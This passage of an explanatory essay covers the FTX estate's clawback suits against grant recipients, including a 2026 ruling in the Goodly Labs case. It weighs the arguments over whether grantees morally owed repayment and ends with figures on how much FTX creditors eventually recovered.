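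Anyone who had signed a tolling agreement could still face a suit. The estate could also have asked the court for more time, though it appears not to have done so. If it undid a payment to a first recipient, it would then have up to a year to pursue anyone who had received the money from that recipient. Grantees abroad might also face claims under their own countries' laws, some of which allow longer, such as six years in New Zealand.

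The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims in 2025, brought at least one large suit after the deadline. It sued the bitcoin mining company Genesis Digital for $1.15 billion, under a 2025 case number, and dropped the suit in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026). It is unclear what allowed the late filing. Genesis Digital was not a grantee, and few grants were large enough to justify a similar effort.

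The estate filed roughly 30 suits in the days around the deadline, as Keely (2024), in *FTX Targets Scaramucci, PACs, Law Firm In Wave Of Suits*, reported. Most concerned business deals or political donations, but White, in *Not just one bad apple*, described five against recipients of grants or similar funding:

- SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, over $1.2 million.
- On Ten Productions, a film company, over $750,000.
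- Goodly Labs, a nonprofit developing AI tools to help people make decisions, over about $685,000.
- Nonlinear, over about $570,000.
- Manifold Markets, over $508,000.

The estate's claim against Nonlinear suggests that the organization received substantial FTX money, although it also lost a promised $250,000. The complaints were not always reliable. The estate's lawyers alleged that On Ten Productions never made its planned documentary about the origins of Covid-19, but White noted that the company released a 90-minute film on the subject in 2024.

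In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop its suits against six political organizations over about $28.75 million in donations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025). It is unclear whether the recipients paid anything in return.

The trust also fought a former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, over his claim to a $650,000 bonus, which he had directed to 1Day Sooner. The trust lost in January 2026 and said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The judge said the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust faced sanctions, according to Law360's *US Coverage*. The dispute was over what FTX owed an employee and did not settle whether grantees could keep their grants.

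### The Goodly Labs ruling

The suit against Goodly Labs was still open in 2026 and led to a ruling on several questions that earlier settlements had left undecided. Goodly had received $500,000 on March 8, 2022, and $185,000 on October 17. The second payment fell within the 90-day window, but the estate again brought fraudulent transfer claims and no preference claim.

Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had come from the FTX Foundation, by then called FTX Philanthropy, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware rejected this argument on February 27, 2026, in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The trust had alleged that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled both the foundation and the companies, financed the foundation mainly with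 customer deposits, and moved the money through it to Goodly on the same day. Owens found that these allegations, if true, were enough to treat the grants as payments by the bankrupt companies.

Owens also accepted that the grants could have formed part of the fraud. The trust alleged that donations improved the public image of FTX's leaders. Owens reasoned that a good reputation could have helped them hide the fraud and attract investors, whose money would replace the missing deposits. The same reasoning could apply to almost any grant the Future Fund announced.

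Goodly won on one point, the trust's claim of unjust enrichment, which is a separate legal ground for recovering a benefit that someone has no right to keep. Owens dismissed this claim because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. She gave the trust 30 days to ask for permission to amend the claim.

At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Owens did not decide whether Goodly had to repay the $685,000, and the trust still had to prove its case.

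## Whether grantees ought to return money already paid

A grantee could have a legal duty to repay FTX money without a moral one, or the reverse. A researcher who had spent a grant on honest work might have lost a clawback suit without having done anything wrong by keeping the money. A researcher with unspent money was probably safe from a suit after November 2024, but might still have had a moral duty to return it if FTX had taken it from customers.

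Acting on a moral duty too early was legally risky. In November 2022, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum advised grantees not to spend the money for the moment, but not to return it either, since anyone who returned it outside the proper legal channels might have to pay twice. An outsider to the movement, writing in *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, thought this advice too timid and wanted grantees to set unspent money aside and tell FTX's new chief executive that they had done so. A commenter warned that if a grantee wrote in such a letter that the money belonged to FTX's creditors, the estate's lawyers could use it in court to demand the whole grant, including what the grantee had already spent or owed in tax.

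### The argument for repayment

An anonymous critic with no ties to FTX or effective altruism made the most sweeping demand, in *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*. The critic wanted grantees to give back all of the money, spent or unspent. The argument has four premises:

1. FTX took the money from its customers.
2. A grant is a gift, not a wage.
3. An innocent person who receives stolen goods has no right to keep them after learning where they came from.
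4. Money that grantees return reaches the victims.

In November 2022 it was unclear when the theft had begun. NunoSempere, replying to the critic, thought FTX had been legitimate until about mid-2022, so earlier grants would not have come from stolen money. Another commenter, on *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, suggested that only part of the Future Fund's money might count as stolen, in which case grantees could fairly return perhaps 20 percent. Later evidence favored the critic. Regulators alleged that FTX had diverted customers' money since 2019. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on seven counts, though he maintains his innocence and has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). This evidence doesn't link any particular grant to a particular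 customer's deposit, but because FTX mixed customers' money with its own, a grantee would have struggled to show that a grant came from honest profits.

Whether a grant is a gift is harder to settle. The critic compared a grant to a donation for a university stadium, which the university has to build but which brings the donor no economic benefit. A commenter replied that many grantees had signed contracts to do particular work. The commenter argued that someone who had done $50,000 worth of research for a $50,000 grant could have spent that time working for someone else, and was in much the same position as a janitor FTX had paid to clean its offices.

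On the day of the bankruptcy, sawyer (2022) started a discussion, *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, about what grantees owed beyond their legal duties. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that grantees could see themselves as having "sold utilons for money", a utilon being an imaginary unit of good. He compared them to an electricity company, which doesn't refund a customer's bills when the customer turns out to be a crook, and saw no reason to hold charity workers to a stricter rule.

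The disagreement is partly about which side of the exchange matters. The test in bankruptcy law is what FTX received, which was usually nothing its creditors could use. The critic's opponent thought it was morally enough that the grantee had given something up. For individuals that seems the fairer test, because a researcher who spends a year on a project has given up that year whoever benefits. But it gives a grantee who has not started work no reason to keep the money.

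The critic illustrated the third premise with a robber who runs around a corner, tosses a stolen wallet to a passerby and disappears. The passerby did nothing wrong by catching it, but should hand it over when the owner arrives. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter in sawyer's discussion, asked whether grantees' landlords would also have to return the rent if grantees had to return their money.

Another commenter, Jason, answered that it made no difference how many times the money had been passed on. He gave the example of a stolen car, which is still stolen after it has passed from a grandmother to a grandchild to a sister. Jason thought the owner's moral claim ends when someone gives fair value for the property with no reason to suspect a theft. By that standard, the landlord could keep the rent and the researcher could keep the pay for finished work, but a charity with an unspent grant would have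 to return it.

Brad West thought grantees should return money only if the law required it, because they would do far more good with it than the average FTX customer would. Ruby replied that this sounded like the reasoning that leads people to commit fraud. West answered that keeping money lawfully, unlike fraud, does not destroy trust. Jason objected that West was volunteering other people's savings for a cause, and asked whether its supporters had first given up as much of their own. West's argument is also too broad, since it would justify a food bank keeping a stolen van if it did more good with the van than the owner would.

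Commenters worried that returned money would not reach the victims because it would be spent on lawyers' fees or go to investors who had bought customers' claims cheaply. One put the FTX Foundation's giving at about $140 million, less than 2 percent of the $8 billion that customers were missing. Repayment could therefore restore little of what was stolen, but it could still be a lot of money to the people who got it back.

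### Unspent money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, still had most of its $1.25 million grant when FTX failed. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". It promised to set aside the full amount and return it once it knew how to do so responsibly, but said it might reconsider if, for example, customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because other supporters were happy to replace the money, and thought it would be harder for organizations that had already spent their grants and had worse fundraising prospects.

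ARC returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses, even though the estate forecast that year that creditors would recover their full claims in dollars. The estate offered GiveWell a similar deduction for costs, so ARC may have negotiated its repayment too.

Writing about the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grant, sawyer expected to return the money if it turned out to have been made immorally, even if that meant canceling projects. The organization eventually returned all its FTX money.

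In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, the blogger at Aceso Under Glass wrote that she had received two grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts, and had a little over $6,000 left when FTX failed. She was under no legal pressure after the deadline passed in November 2024, and did nothing for several months. Everyone she knew was keeping their money. But she kept imagining having to justify keeping hers to a stranger, and none of her reasons seemed very good.

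She could have earned the remaining money by doing another project, since before the bankruptcy her regrantor had given her permission to use the grant for any reasonable project. She decided against this because FTX's leaders had stolen at least partly to pay for such projects, and carrying them out would reward the theft. She compared the modern economy to a goose that lays golden eggs and each theft to a little poison, and she argued that the trust that makes everyone richer breaks down if people may steal for a good enough cause.

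Yudkowsky accepted that denying FTX the good it had hoped to buy was a valid reason to repay, but would have left repayment to people who could afford it. He thought grantees who still meant to do the work could keep the money. If they could no longer do it, returning some or all of the money might make sense once it was clear that it would reach injured customers. The Aceso Under Glass writer, a freelancer with savings and a few thousand dollars left over, could afford to repay, so the two might well have agreed about her case. They would disagree about whether a financially comfortable grantee who still wanted to do the project should repay. Her position is stronger in that case, because a grantee who has neither started work nor made commitments loses only an opportunity by stopping.

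For months she emailed an address the estate had set up for voluntary returns, but she got no reply. She then considered supporting investigative journalism about cryptocurrency, but found nobody suitable who would take the money. She finally chose Feeding America, a charity that distributes food in the United States, because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty. She sent the donation on October 17, 2025, which kept the money away from causes FTX favored but did not help FTX's customers.

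Organizations also had to decide how much of their FTX money was unspent. Suppose a nonprofit had $3 million, received $1 million from FTX and then spent $2 million. None of the FTX money is left if the nonprofit counts it as spent first, but the full $1 million is left if it counts it as spent last. A commenter under *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* favored a proportional rule, which would leave $500,000 to return, but admitted that the answer could change if the nonprofit did the calculation month by month.

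### Money spent on finished work

The two sides came closest to agreeing about payment for finished work. After several exchanges, the critic conceded that it would be "asking too much" for grantees to return money they had already spent, and called full repayment ideal but unrealistic. The Aceso Under Glass writer went further and thought people had a right to keep what they had earned.

One commenter imagined a mechanic who repairs a thief's car and receives $3,000 of stolen money. The thief then wrecks the car and dies penniless, so either the mechanic or the victim must take the loss. The commenter would let the mechanic keep the money, arguing that society depends on workers being confident that they can keep fair pay. The commenter would choose this rule even without knowing whether they would be the mechanic or the victim.

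### A person who left a job for the grant

Anthony Fleming, a grantee in sawyer's discussion, thought returning the money would be good in principle, but he had no other job and was paying rent from his grant. RavenclawPrefect pointed out that someone would face hardship either way, and guessed that losing $10,000 would hurt the typical FTX customer more than the typical grantee.

Jason thought grantees should be able to keep enough to avoid real hardship, but not enough to wait for an ideal job in effective altruism, and that the movement should pay for any extra time it wanted to give them. Open Philanthropy's call for applications offered a way to do this, since people who wanted to set their FTX money aside could apply.

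Aceso Under Glass describes a friend of the writer who quit her job and moved to another country because of an FTX grant. The post counts the cost of moving back and starting again as money already spent, and suggests that the friend might have to return only part of the rest. This seems right, because otherwise she would end up poorer than if FTX had never offered her anything. Keeping the entire grant would need further justification.

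### An organization that can repay only with other donors' money

A nonprofit that has spent its grant can repay it only with money from other donors. If it used the FTX money to do more of its usual work, repaying may leave it roughly where it would have been without FTX. But the repayment then comes from donors who had nothing to do with the fraud, and the people their gifts would have helped go without that help. One of the critic's opponents asked whether an organization with ten researchers should fire them all and go bankrupt to return last year's funding.

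In sawyer's discussion, MichaelStJules wanted large funders to repay the money on behalf of grantees. He wanted each cause's repayments to come from its own budget, so that Bankman-Fried's fraud would not leave the long-term projects he favored with a larger share of the movement's funding. Jaan Tallinn's payment of Lightcone's settlement was close to this, since most of it was an advance on his later donations to Lightcone.

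GiveWell made its repayment from unrestricted funds to protect the charities it had supported. It prepared public statements in case anyone asked about the settlement, but had received no inquiries when it wrote its update. This is slight evidence that repayment doesn't do much for a charity's reputation. According to Fortune, Stanford University, which had far more money, said in 2023 that it would return all its FTX gifts, allegedly worth $5.5 million.

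### How far FTX's customers got their money back

Few people expected customers to recover much. In November 2022 investors were buying customers' claims for 5 to 8 cents on the dollar, according to a commenter under *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*. But FTX's remaining investments did well. The estate had paid out nearly $10 billion before it announced another payment of about $900 million for July 31, 2026, according to The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth wave* (2026). The table shows the cumulative share of approved claims paid in the last two rounds, using figures from FTX (2026), HODL FM and EconoTimes.

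| Type of claim | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger claims by customers of the international exchange | 96% | 105% |
| Larger claims by customers of the US exchange | 100% | 105% |
| General unsecured claims and cryptocurrency loans | 100% | 103% |
| Small "convenience" claims | 120% | 120% |

Not everyone had been paid by October 2026, because the estate was still reviewing disputed claims and pays only people who pass its identity checks and meet its other requirements.

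The percentages are shares of each claim's dollar value on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Most of FTX's creditors had small claims, according to The Block. A creditor with $1,000 of bitcoin on the exchange that day, for example, would have received $1,200. By 2025 the same bitcoin was worth about $6,000, based on the sixfold rise that the Aceso Under Glass writer cited. Customers objected to missing these gains and to receiving cash instead of their coins. In the estate's defense, US bankruptcy law values claims in dollars on the filing date, and FTX no longer had most of the coins its customers thought they owned.

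Customers with larger claims did not do especially well, even if they had held dollars. HODL FM reports that the 120 percent on small claims includes interest. If the extra 5 percent on larger customer claims is also interest, it comes to about 1.3 percent a year from the bankruptcy to July 2026, or somewhat more allowing for earlier payments, which is still below US inflation over that period.

The estate's payouts weaken the argument that returning grant money helps victims, though they do not change where the grants came from or whether they were gifts. The roughly $70 million that nonprofits had repaid by 2024 is less than 1 percent of what the estate has paid out, and some of the money went to investors who had bought claims. An investor who bought one of the larger customer claims for 5 to 8 cents on the dollar and kept it would have collected 13 to 21 times the purchase price, while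 the customer who sold it got only the sale price.

In 2022 Jason thought grantees could ethically keep money that would otherwise go to FTX's shareholders, but he doubted that shareholders would receive any. FTX later scheduled a payment to preferred shareholders for May 2026, but under a separate agreement, so the payment does not show that returned grants went to them.

The repayments also make it less clear that an unspent grant still belongs to someone else. By the court's valuation, most customers have recovered what FTX owed them, and ARC's staff had said that this kind of change might alter their decision. Customers who wanted their coins back can still say that FTX owes them much more. The Aceso Under Glass writer agreed with them on valuation, but she gave up the money mainly because she did not want FTX's leaders to get the projects they had stolen to fund. That reason would hold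 even if every customer had been fully repaid.
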